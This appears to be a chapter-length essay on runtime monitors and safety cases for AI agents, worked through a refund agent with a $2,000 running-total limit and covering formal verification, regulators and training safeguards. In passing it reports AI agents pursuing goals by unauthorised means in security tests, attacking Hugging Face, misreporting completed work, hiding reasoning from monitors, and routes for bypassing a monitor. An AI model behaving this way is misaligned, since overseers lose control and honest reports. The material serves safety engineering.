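Engineers normally have to verify the backup controller before the flight, which rules out some controllers that work well but are hard to analyse. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this step. In one case study, neural networks control groups of F-16s and occasionally give unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions.

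Runtime assurance can make a system less useful. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that the unverified controller can operate only where engineers have certified the backup, so if they certify cautiously, some of the controller's ability goes unused. Control can also switch rapidly between the two near the edge of the safe set, which makes the motion jerky. Wang and colleagues describe an alternative, filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. This is sensible for steering but less so for refunds, because if an agent has promised a customer $250 and the filter reduces the payment to $200 without notice, the amount is safe but the customer has been misled.

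### A running total for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's payment software rejects any single refund above $200. An agent could still pay out $8,000 by making 40 refunds of $200 to one customer, because the software checks each refund separately and never checks the total.

To limit the sum, the shop decides that no customer may receive more than $2,000 in a month. A monitor keeps a running total *S* for each customer, including payments that are still in the queue. When the agent requests a refund of *r* dollars, the monitor applies one rule:

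- If *r* is positive and *S* + *r* ≤ 2,000, add *r* to *S* and send the payment.
- Otherwise, block the payment and pass the claim to a person.

The proof is by induction. At the start of the month, *S* is 0, which is within the limit. If *S* is at most 2,000 before a request, the request either leaves it unchanged or changes it to *S* + *r*, which the monitor has already checked is at most 2,000. *S* is therefore at most 2,000 after every request. In the example, the first ten refunds go through and the monitor blocks the other 30.

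The barrier certificate is *B*(*S*) = *S* − 2,000. It rises with every payment, so it fails the stricter definition, but it meets the three conditions above.

The limit holds for the varied, forty-turn and erratic agents, even if a fraudster fully controls what the agent writes. The monitor does not improve the agent. The forty-turn agent still tries to overpay from turn 41, but the agent and monitor together stay within the limit.

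The proof also depends on details of the monitor. If *S* is $1,900 and the monitor handles two $100 requests at once, it may check both against $1,900 and approve both, bringing the total to $2,100. It therefore has to process one request at a time. It also has to reject negative amounts, because a "refund" of −$500 would lower the total and allow more payments. An engineer can check these details in a program of a few dozen lines.

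The monitor should therefore be small and separate. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend separating the parts of a system that control hazards from those that do its general work, so that as little as possible needs the strictest checking. Under their *dependability perspective*, engineers put minimal trust in the AI and surround it with simpler parts they can understand thoroughly. They contrast this with the *trustworthiness perspective*, under which engineers try to justify confidence in the AI itself through training, testing and internal safeguards. Most real systems fall between the two.

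The shop can enforce the identity check in the same way if the monitor blocks payment until the identity software, which the agent can't alter, confirms who the customer is. The one-day limit for an answer from a person is harder to enforce, because the agent can break it by doing nothing. If staff can answer 30 claims an hour and 300 are already waiting, a new claim will wait ten hours, so the monitor has to pass to staff any claim the agent hasn't settled within 14 hours. If more than 720 claims are waiting, even a claim passed on immediately will be answered late. The shop can therefore guarantee an answer within a day only if it can limit how fast claims arrive or add staff.

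### What the monitor leaves open

The proof covers only the total. An agent could stay far below $2,000 while misleading customers about their rights. It could also defeat the limit's purpose by marking a delivered parcel as lost, if that makes another system send the customer a second television. The shop could add a rule against each of these, but only after somebody has thought of it.

A monitor can also work from wrong information. If the bank makes a payment but its confirmation never arrives, and the software then deletes the payment from the total, *S* will be too low from then on. The refund monitor reads its total from a ledger, but a self-driving car's monitor needs the positions of other vehicles, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that finding these usually requires machine learning. The monitor may therefore apply a proven rule to wrong positions. They suggest combining different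 kinds of sensor and model, and restricting each to narrow conditions in which engineers can test it more thoroughly. The shop would have the same difficulty if its monitor had to judge from a photograph whether a kettle was broken.

Actions that are harmless alone can do damage together. A fraudster with 1,000 accounts could collect $2 million without breaking the limit on any of them. A cap on the shop's total payments would help only a little. If the shop pays out about $450,000 on a normal day and sets the cap at $600,000 to allow for busy ones, a fraudster could still take about $150,000 on a normal day without exceeding the cap. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many major accidents, including those at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, involved unexpected interactions between parts, sometimes when every part was working as specified. They attribute many such failures to engineers drawing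 the system's boundary too narrowly.

Finally, some tasks have no safe fallback. A failed train can stop, and a customer whose refund is blocked can wait, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Auto GCAS needs a manoeuvre that works. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may do harm whether it continues or stops. Refusing to help someone in a mental health crisis isn't a safe fallback either. In these cases, designers have to find a state from which recovery is possible and keep the system close to it, or accept that they can't give this kind of guarantee.

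### Proofs about the model itself

A proof about the model could in principle cover behaviour that no monitor checks. In *neural-network verification*, researchers use software to try to prove that a statement holds for every input in a given range. The simplest method starts with lower and upper limits on the inputs, then calculates limits for every number in each layer in turn, up to the output. The true output always lies within the final limits, but these can be far too wide to prove the statement.

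For example, a network might copy its input *x* into two numbers, *a* and *b*, and output *a* − *b*, which is always 0. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the method calculates that *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 1, which gives an output between −1 and 1. Because it doesn't record that *a* and *b* are equal, it can't prove that the output stays below 0.5. More elaborate methods track some of these relationships but need more computing. Wang and colleagues report that researchers use such methods to verify systems with neural-network controllers, although the excess width of the calculated ranges can build up over time.

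Language models are much larger. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that proofs that treat a model's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. That may be too strong for a property that holds by a wide margin, but rounding can decide which word the model outputs when two tokens are nearly tied.

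Some supporters of formal proof agree about the size of the problem. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the researcher Steve Omohundro accepts that verifying transformers, the networks behind language models, is unlikely to be practical. Ammann directs a research programme on mathematical guarantees at ARIA, a British government research agency. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that a direct proof may be infeasible even for a network that controls a power grid. She favours *neural certificates*, which are functions like *B* that an AI finds by training and a small, trusted program then checks. Finding a certificate may take a lot of computation, but checking it takes much less.

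The refund agent is hard to verify for reasons besides size. Ordinary sampling gives every token a nonzero probability, so no tool can prove that the model will never write "refund $500", because that claim is false. The shop could try to prove that the probability is tiny, but the proof would have to hold for every conversation a customer could invent.

### Safety filters for language-model agents

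Developers have made more progress with filters that check an agent's actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. It identifies runtime monitoring as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but finds that monitoring's guarantees cover only one or a few steps.

As the running total shows, a one-step check can be enough for a long task if the monitor tracks the right quantity and always has a safe option left. Nobody has such a quantity for a rule like "do not help with a scam". Each reply to a scammer may look innocent, and a classifier that judges the whole conversation will sometimes be wrong. A developer can measure the classifier's error rate but can't use the classifier in a proof the way the shop uses addition.

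The survey also reports a "verifier tax". In one study of agents on τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test described earlier, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. Two other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. For example, a refund agent whose payment is blocked might give up or tell the customer that the money is on its way. The customer would still have no refund, even though the monitor had kept the total within bounds. The main result comes from a single study, so the size of this effect in other settings is uncertain.

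Filters need precise rules, but most companies write their policies in ordinary language. The survey found that automatic translations into formal rules usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. For instance, a policy might allow returns within 30 days of delivery, while the formal rule counts from the date of the order. A verifier could then prove that the agent follows the formal rule, even though the agent would wrongly refuse refunds to customers with slow deliveries. The survey concludes that no current approach is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of its rules and compatible with a useful agent.

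### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of guarantee from single quantities to an AI system's effects on the world, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including any uncertainty. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where a full proof is impossible, they would accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm.

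They argue that testing can't provide this much confidence, because users found ways around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release even though OpenAI had tested it for months. They also compare AI with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge engineers had a theory of their materials, and nobody yet has a comparable theory of language models.

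Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because people have to be convinced that the world model matches the world before they can trust the proof. He would rather put the effort directly into working out what might go wrong. Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature, just as we can know that an orbit stays in [0, 1] without knowing where it is. She would also verify an AI's plans over short periods and have a monitor switch to a backup when observations contradict the model.

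Hatfield-Dodds considers such monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection is mostly about the word "guarantee". The proof depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model is still accurate, so it makes sense to have both. But "guaranteed safe" suggests more than a proof that depends on a model, and another commenter on Ammann's post, who works on the approach, calls the name a misnomer if the proof is one layer of protection among several.

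Their dispute about DNA shows how much a guarantee depends on its specification. Omohundro and Max Tegmark proposed formal proofs for machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds understood this to mean proving that each sequence is harmless to humans, which he says would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark meant a gatekeeper that lets the machine make only sequences on an approved list. That is far more achievable because, as with the refund monitor, the proof concerns the list, and human experts decide what goes on it. If the experts approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine can make it and the proof will still hold.

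Advocates and critics disagree less about where the approach could work. Ammann recommends it for well-understood systems that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains, and does not think it is a promising way to make chatbots safe. Hatfield-Dodds complains that when advocates call guarantees feasible, they mean for closed domains like these, but when they call them necessary, they mean for current or near-future AI in general. His criticism of the broader case is fair, and he asks for a working demonstration. Bloomfield and Rushby also call the proposal speculative. They doubt that anyone can yet understand AI components well enough to rule out faults, so they rely on guards and backups to contain them.

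ARIA's programme has since changed direction. ARIA cancelled a planned machine-learning phase because it expected leading models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). It moved £18 million into tools that help AI systems write and check proofs. Ammann's 2026 thesis also says that countries are now less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where the proofs are about ordinary software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise expects AI coding agents to make formal verification practical for much more of the software around AI systems, but warns that verification can't remove every risk.

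### What undecidability excludes

Some researchers argue that guarantees for advanced AI are impossible even in principle. They start from the proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the *halting problem*). *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends this to program behaviour. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

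*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains how Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to safety. For any program P that does nothing unsafe itself, one can write a new program that runs P and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe if and only if P stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program is unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Since a superintelligent AI might run any program, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody could ensure it is safe.

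CSER replies that the theorem is about a single procedure for all programs, while engineers need a proof about only one program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers can also restrict the program, by writing it in a form that is easy to verify or by preventing the AI from running arbitrary code. In a reply to Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro similarly argues that people should design systems so that their safety can be verified. A checker may also answer "don't know", and the operator can then refuse to run the program.

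Other impossibility results also depend on strict definitions. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible if "safe" means that a system never makes a false claim and "general intelligence" means that it always matches or exceeds human ability. The result does not rule out a safe, trusted system that sometimes declines a question a person could answer. NIST (2026) extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI security and concludes that operators should keep monitoring and updating their systems.

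CSER's suggestion that designers can keep AI from running arbitrary code is less reassuring now than in 2021, because many agents write and run programs. For these agents, it is better to wrap the program in a monitor that checks its actions. If the unsafe step in Alfonseca and colleagues' example were a request to refund $5,000, sent through the refund monitor, there would still be no general way to predict whether the request would arrive, because that depends on whether P stops. But the monitor would block the request if it arrived, so total refunds would be at most $2,000 either way.

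The wrapper has to cover every route to the harm. Anthropic's evaluators believed their models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. If the refund agent can also send money through a forgotten payment account, the proof about the monitor will still be correct, but it will no longer limit what the shop can lose.

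## What each finding does to a safety case

The proof about the refund monitor limits the shop's losses only if every payment goes through the monitor, which the shop has to show separately. A *safety case* combines the proof with that evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The claims the shop can make in its safety case depend on whether its agent is unpredictable, unstable or both.

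### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about a system in a stated environment. The developer divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. *Safety Cases* (2024) shows the result as a flow chart, with rectangles for claims and parallelograms for the strategies that justify them. For the monthly refund limit, the shop might write:

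- Main claim: no customer receives more than $2,000 in refunds in a month.
- Subclaim 1: every refund passes through the monitor. The evidence is a list of who and what can send money from the shop's accounts.
- Subclaim 2: the monitor blocks any refund that would take its total above $2,000. The evidence is the proof and a review of the code.
- Subclaim 3: the monitor's total is correct. The evidence is a comparison with the bank's records.

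Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, expect each step to be deductive, so that if the subclaims are true, the larger claim must be true. The shop's argument fails this test because all three subclaims can be true while a customer with two accounts receives $4,000. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a doubt a *defeater*. The shop has to either refute it, perhaps by showing that each customer can open only one account, or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

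They also separate what a test measured from the conclusion people want to draw. Getting from the measurement "We ran 300 conversations and saw no overpayment" to the conclusion "The agent overpays in less than 1% of conversations" requires a theory. Here that theory is the rule of three, which assumes that the runs are independent and the mix of customers is realistic.

Evidence can also fit the opposite claim equally well. The shop would see ten identical answers in 20-turn tests from either the scripted agent or the forty-turn agent, so those answers give no reason to believe one explanation over the other. Three hundred clean runs are slightly stronger evidence. An agent that never overpays would always produce them, and the erratic agent would produce them about 37% of the time, so they favour the agent that never overpays by about 2.7 to 1.

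Bloomfield and Rushby say a finished safety case should state both how safe the system is and how confident the assessor is in that judgment. In some sketches of safety cases, Anthropic says a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It aims for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

### What the shop can claim for each agent

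| Agent | Claim | Evidence that carries it | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted | It keeps its limits for 60 turns and gives the same answer to the same complaint | Inspection of the script, plus tests | Release it, and test again after each change |
| Varied | It keeps its limits for 60 turns | Enough clean runs, or a proof about a monitor | Accept the variation |
| Forty-turn | It keeps its limits for 40 turns | Departures at each turn, plus knowledge of the cause | Shorten the horizon to 40 turns, or redesign |
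| Erratic | It overpays in at most about 1 conversation in 200 | 20 departures in 6,000 test conversations | Add a monitor, or withhold the agent |

The scripted agent's safety case is the easiest to make, but the agent may not need a language model. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that if designers could specify the right response to every input, they could probably write ordinary software to produce those responses.

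Adelard describes three claims a developer might make about an AI component. The first is that the rest of the system can tolerate anything the component does. The second is that the component could cause harm but other parts of the system prevent it. The third is that some risk of harm remains but is acceptable because the AI prevents greater risks.

The varied agent might support the first claim, because the shop accepts any offer up to $200. But Adelard warns that staying within safe limits is not enough to justify using AI, since a random number generator could do the same. A program that refunded a random sum between $0 and $200 would never exceed the shop's limit. The shop must also show that the agent handles complaints better than the alternatives.

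Unless an engineer knows why the forty-turn agent fails, clean results up to turn 40 give only an upper limit on its departure rate. An engineer who knows that the instruction drops out at turn 41 can explain why the problem starts there and redesign the software so that the model receives the instruction on every turn. The redesigned agent then needs its own tests. Retraining the model instead would require much more testing, because Adelard expects retraining to change behaviour in ways that may have no apparent connection with the fault.

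The erratic agent's rate of 1 in 200 is far above the 1 in 10,000 that the shop tolerates. The shop can make Adelard's second claim for the amount if it has a monitor on payments, and could attempt the third if it doesn't. If human staff overpay in 1 conversation in 50, replacing them with the erratic agent would reduce the number of overpayments, so withholding it would lose the shop more money unless the agent's errors were much larger. The shop would therefore have to compare the sizes of the errors as well as their number.

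Withholding a model is the right remedy when no monitor can check the behaviour that causes concern. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A spending cap wouldn't correct a false report to a user.

Developers can also apply remedies in sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole trajectories, then restored limited access. This is the company's own account of its product, but the order makes sense because the failures showed what the new tests and monitors had to detect.

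### The cost of confusing the two properties

Suppose the shop decides that its erratic agent is "inconsistent" and makes it always take its most likely action. One message in 200 gives the agent a 60% chance of overpaying, and the others give it none. Before the change, the agent overpays on 0.3% of messages. Afterwards it overpays on 0.5%, and a customer who finds one of those messages can trigger an overpayment every time. If the chance had been 40%, the same change would have eliminated the overpayments. In both cases the agent now gives the same answer whenever a message is repeated, so the shop can't tell from that consistency which has happened.

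The change also means that repeating a message adds no evidence. If the shop sends 1,000 messages 30 times each and sees no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, 30 times the rate it tolerates. A team that counted these as 30,000 separate tests would wrongly think it had met the requirement.

The opposite mistake, treating harmless variation as a fault, can cause a departure where there was none. Suppose the shop sends a conversation to staff whenever the varied agent's offer differs from its usual one. With 10,000 conversations a day and an unusual offer in 20% of them, staff receive 2,000 extra claims daily. If they can handle 720 of these, the queue grows by 1,280 a day. By the second day, some customers will be waiting longer than the shop's one-day limit, even though the agent kept within all its limits.

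### Predicting a more intelligent system

Some researchers would object that the shop has it easy because it understands payments better than its agent does. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a *superintelligence*, a system more intelligent than any person. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the system's decisions.
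2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as intelligent as the system.
4. But the system is, by definition, more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof is strongest against the claim that someone can predict every decision. It doesn't rule out predicting some of them, since a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still beat chance, and suggests that decisions become more surprising as the gap in intelligence between the AI and the predictor grows.

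He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe. For that to follow, he must also assume that people can't keep a system safe without predicting its actions, and the refund monitor is a small counterexample to that assumption.

However, his argument also casts doubt on the assumption that the monitor covers everything. He discusses *strong cognitive uncontainability*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's term for an agent's ability to win by using options that people did not imagine, could not invent and would not have understood in advance. One argument for taking this seriously is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth. A tenth-century king could have posted guards at every door of a council chamber, but he could not have known to look for a radio transmitter.

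The shop could make the same mistake. A very persuasive agent might convince an employee to send money by bank transfer, which bypasses the monitor. The shop won't block or test a route that nobody there has thought of. So when a system is much more intelligent than its assessors, its unpredictability is a reason to doubt that they have written the right bounds and covered every way of breaking them.

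OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman make a similar argument. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they say that even a fully aligned system, which behaves as people intend, could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They propose limits on how far such systems may surpass human abilities. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

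### Foreseeing the win without the moves

*Vinge's principle* is that a less intelligent agent can't predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. Anyone designing an agent more intelligent than themselves therefore has to judge whether they can know enough about the results to approve the design without predicting exactly what the agent will do.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that people can sometimes predict the outcome of an intelligent agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves, because the agent's unpredictability is different from that of a random number generator. A weak chess player can't predict the next move of a strong engine, because the engine is more skilled, or of a program that picks legal moves at random. But the player can confidently predict that the engine will win because of that skill, and that the random program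 will lose.

This answer depends on knowing what the engine is trying to do. Suppose the shop is 95% sure that its agent is trying to settle valid claims. The other 5% is the possibility that training has taught it to make customers go away happy, even if that means paying false claims. If *G* stands for the goal, then

P(bad result) = Σ P(*G*) × P(bad result given *G*)

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of pursuing the second goal, and only that goal leads to a bad result. If the agent is weak and achieves its goal in half of its attempts, the chance of a bad result is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. If it is very capable and always achieves its goal, the chance is 5%. We can forecast the result of each goal more accurately for the more capable agent, but the same uncertainty about its goal makes a bad result twice as likely.

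Chess also has a closed set of rules, so an engine can't win by moving its opponent's pieces. In AISI's security tests, the evaluators knew the objective they had assigned to the agents, but some agents pursued it by unauthorised means. A forecast that the agents would try hard to succeed was correct, but it gave no assurance that they would stay within scope.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that we may be able to list a fairly small number of plausible goals and work out where each would lead. This helps with planning only if the real goal is on the list. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposes trying to rule out some results instead. For example, chemistry gives us good reason to believe that no amount of intelligence can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The proof about the running total also rules out a result, because even a clever agent can't make 1,900 + 200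 come to less than 2,000.

A safety case for a much more capable system can't rely on the system's skill at pursuing a goal. It needs good evidence about the goal itself, or strong reasons to believe that the system can't reach the things it might damage. Evidence about the goal is hard to trust if the system can recognise tests, and as the system gains tools and contact with people, it becomes harder to establish that those things are out of its reach.

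### Putting predictability before performance

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses a different argument to conclude that developers should put predictability before performance. It describes six imaginary self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. Car A's performance depends mainly on how winding the road is and car B's on how foggy it is, while the performance of cars E and F follows no simple pattern. Passengers can avoid winding roads in car A, but they can't tell which trips to avoid in car F.

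The argument requires predicting whether a system will succeed or cause harm, not its exact wording. The paper proposes finding a system's *validity envelope*, the conditions in which people can reliably predict that it will work. A system that isn't robust can still be useful as long as people use it only inside its envelope. The forty-turn agent's envelope is its first 40 turns, but nobody has found one for the erratic agent.

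In one experiment in the paper, a small separate model predicted when GPT-3 models would fail at reformatting data. Researchers rejected tasks for which it gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from 55.2% across all tasks to 69.2% among those that remained. Such a filter could save a data team time and money, but it couldn't enforce a payment limit, because more than half of the failures got through.

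The paper measures unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor of a given type can achieve. If an agent departs from its limits at random at the rate *p*, the best forecast is *p* itself, and the average squared error is

*p*(1 − *p*)

This score is about 0.0001 for an agent that overpays in 1 conversation in 10,000, and 0, the best possible, for an agent that always overpays. The paper acknowledges that a model that always fails is fully predictable, and recommends balancing predictability against performance.

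A shop shouldn't accept more overpayments in return for better forecasts of them, so balancing the two would be too lenient for safety limits. It would do better to exclude every agent that exceeds the tolerated rate under its intended conditions, then prefer the more predictable of the rest. It can apply the same test to the forty-turn agent with the handover in place, because the agent and the handover together are a different system from the agent alone.

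### Unpredictability that causes harm within the limits

The shop can ignore harmless variation only if nobody else's safety depends on anticipating what the agent will do. A person supervising an AI system needs to anticipate its behaviour. Adelard says supervision works only if the person can recognise when to step in and has time to bring the system to a safe state. A capable system may start a good plan with steps so unusual that they look like a failure. The supervisor may then interrupt it halfway, which can itself be dangerous. After many false alarms, the supervisor may start to ignore real failures.

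Adelard adds that organisations often put a person in this position to take the blame, even though the person can't always spot or explain the AI's mistakes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites a study suggesting that this weakness is real. People's estimates of a question's difficulty are a good guide to whether a language model will answer it correctly, but in practice people make poor use of them when looking for errors.

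Other drivers have to predict what a self-driving car will do without being able to read its software. Suppose the car brakes hard for a plastic bag while a driver follows 15 metres behind, both at 50 km/h. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by about 14 metres for each second the driver takes to react. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs 21 metres and hits the car, while one who expected it to stop and reacts in 0.7 seconds needs only 10 metres and stops in time. In both cases, the self-driving car may have stayed within every limit on its speed and braking.

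Accident investigators may not be able to reproduce a fault that occurs by chance. If it occurs in 1 run in 300, an engineer who repeats the conversation 300 times has only a 63% chance of seeing it. To find out what happened and why, investigators therefore need a complete record of the original run, including the model's version, everything it received and the random numbers used in sampling. Even with that record, an exact replay may need slower software that always adds numbers in the same order. Adelard says that AI components, like any software, always give the same output for the same input. That isn't true of most language-model services from the customer's point of view, so a safety case that relies on this claim needs evidence that it holds for the system in question.

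In each of these situations, the operator can express the need for predictability as a limit on the agent's behaviour. The shop could require the agent to announce any refund above $100 one minute before sending it. The agent's words and offers can still vary, but a supervisor knows about the refund in advance and has time to stop it. Sending such a refund unannounced breaks the limit, and the shop can test for that in the usual way.

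### Keeping to the wrong limits

Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering into eight steps. Early steps describe the environment, look for hazards and check that the safety requirements deal with them. A later step, verification, checks that the finished system meets those requirements. They report that verification failures have caused no accidents of modern aircraft, and that investigators have traced all the system failures to mistakes in checking the requirements, sometimes combined with errors in adjacent steps.

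The fatal crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft are an example. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both crashes, the sensor reading was false. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the crashes to the developers' failure to deal with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. The software could cause a disaster without behaving randomly or violating its specification, so more tests against that specification probably would not have revealed the problem.

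The refund shop could make a smaller mistake of the same kind. Suppose customers pass the identity check by giving the order number, which is also printed on the parcel label. Even if the agent completes the check before every payment for a million conversations, anyone who takes a label from a bin can claim somebody else's refund. To find this fault, the shop has to start from the harm, a refund to the wrong person, and ask how it could happen.

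Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI safety work for neglecting this part of the process. They say the proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI covers only three of the eight steps and doesn't explicitly address hazard analysis, the validation of requirements or the overall safety case. The early steps are especially hard for general-purpose models because the developer doesn't know where customers will use the model. The shop knows where it will use its agent, so it has to do most of this work itself.

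### What regulators ask for

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted software tools whose output varies, even though aviation has a reputation for demanding *determinism*, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. DO-178B, an earlier version of the main standard for airborne software, applied such a rule to the tools that developers use to build and check their code. In Order 8110.49, the FAA interpreted the rule less strictly and counted a tool with varying output as deterministic if the developer could show that every possible output was correct.

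Flight software has to meet requirements that engineers can verify, which is much easier when its behaviour is repeatable. If a program always responds to a test in the same way, engineers need to run that test only once. But, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, the FAA certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Software that always does the same thing may be safe in one aircraft and dangerous in another.

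In the UK's civil nuclear industry, the safety case for a computer-based system requires the developer to show that it was produced to an excellent standard and someone independent to assess whether it is fit for purpose. In its study, Adelard finds both difficult for AI, because good practice is still changing and testers usually have to treat the model as a black box. Adelard recommends basing most of the case on the wider system that contains the AI. It expects fully autonomous AI to be acceptable only where it does not affect safety or where outside constraints keep it safe, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

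The study treats the mix of inputs as part of the operating environment, as does the shop's fuller statement of its bounds. According to the study, AI that continues to learn after release is infeasible to justify in most cases.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of a medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it intends to make to the device's AI, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The plan limits how the device may change between versions. It wouldn't cover an unannounced update to a model the manufacturer rents from another company, because the manufacturer couldn't describe or test that change in advance.

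Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. "Consistently" here means maintaining those levels, not giving identical answers. The article also requires resilience to errors and faults, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It doesn't define an "appropriate" level, so the developer still has to state the limits and justify them.

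These sources differ mainly in what they cover. The EU article covers a system's performance over its whole life, the FDA procedure covers changes to the system, and the nuclear study concentrates on the protections around it. A developer could satisfy any of them with a system whose exact output nobody can predict, though the evidence would be harder to collect. Under all three, a developer whose system gives identical answers would still need evidence that those answers are safe.

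### Safety cases for training

A model can cause harm before its developer releases it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, because unexpected complexity at each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

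It is hard to make a safety case for a model during training because the model keeps changing. If a test found no problems last week, that result applies to an earlier version. The safety case therefore has to rely heavily on containment and monitoring, which can work whatever the model has just learned.

OpenAI's guidelines recommend attacking the test environment with versions of the model from the same training run to find weaknesses, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also call for live monitoring and transcripts that nobody can alter. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from a monitor. Developers should track how often the model recognises tests and set a rate at which they stop the run.

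According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The pause doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will do next, but it does depend on the monitor detecting a problem.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a safety case that follows them doesn't show how safe the model is for customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the process by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. The company relies mostly on containment during training, and more on the model's own behaviour and other controls as the model gains wider access. This order is sensible, but it requires stronger evidence about behaviour just as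 users and tasks become more varied.

The reviewers all belong to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in building a safety case, which is a good reason to require independent assessment, as the British nuclear industry does. A manager with a veto can stop a colleague who is rushing, but is less likely to notice an assumption that everyone in the company shares.
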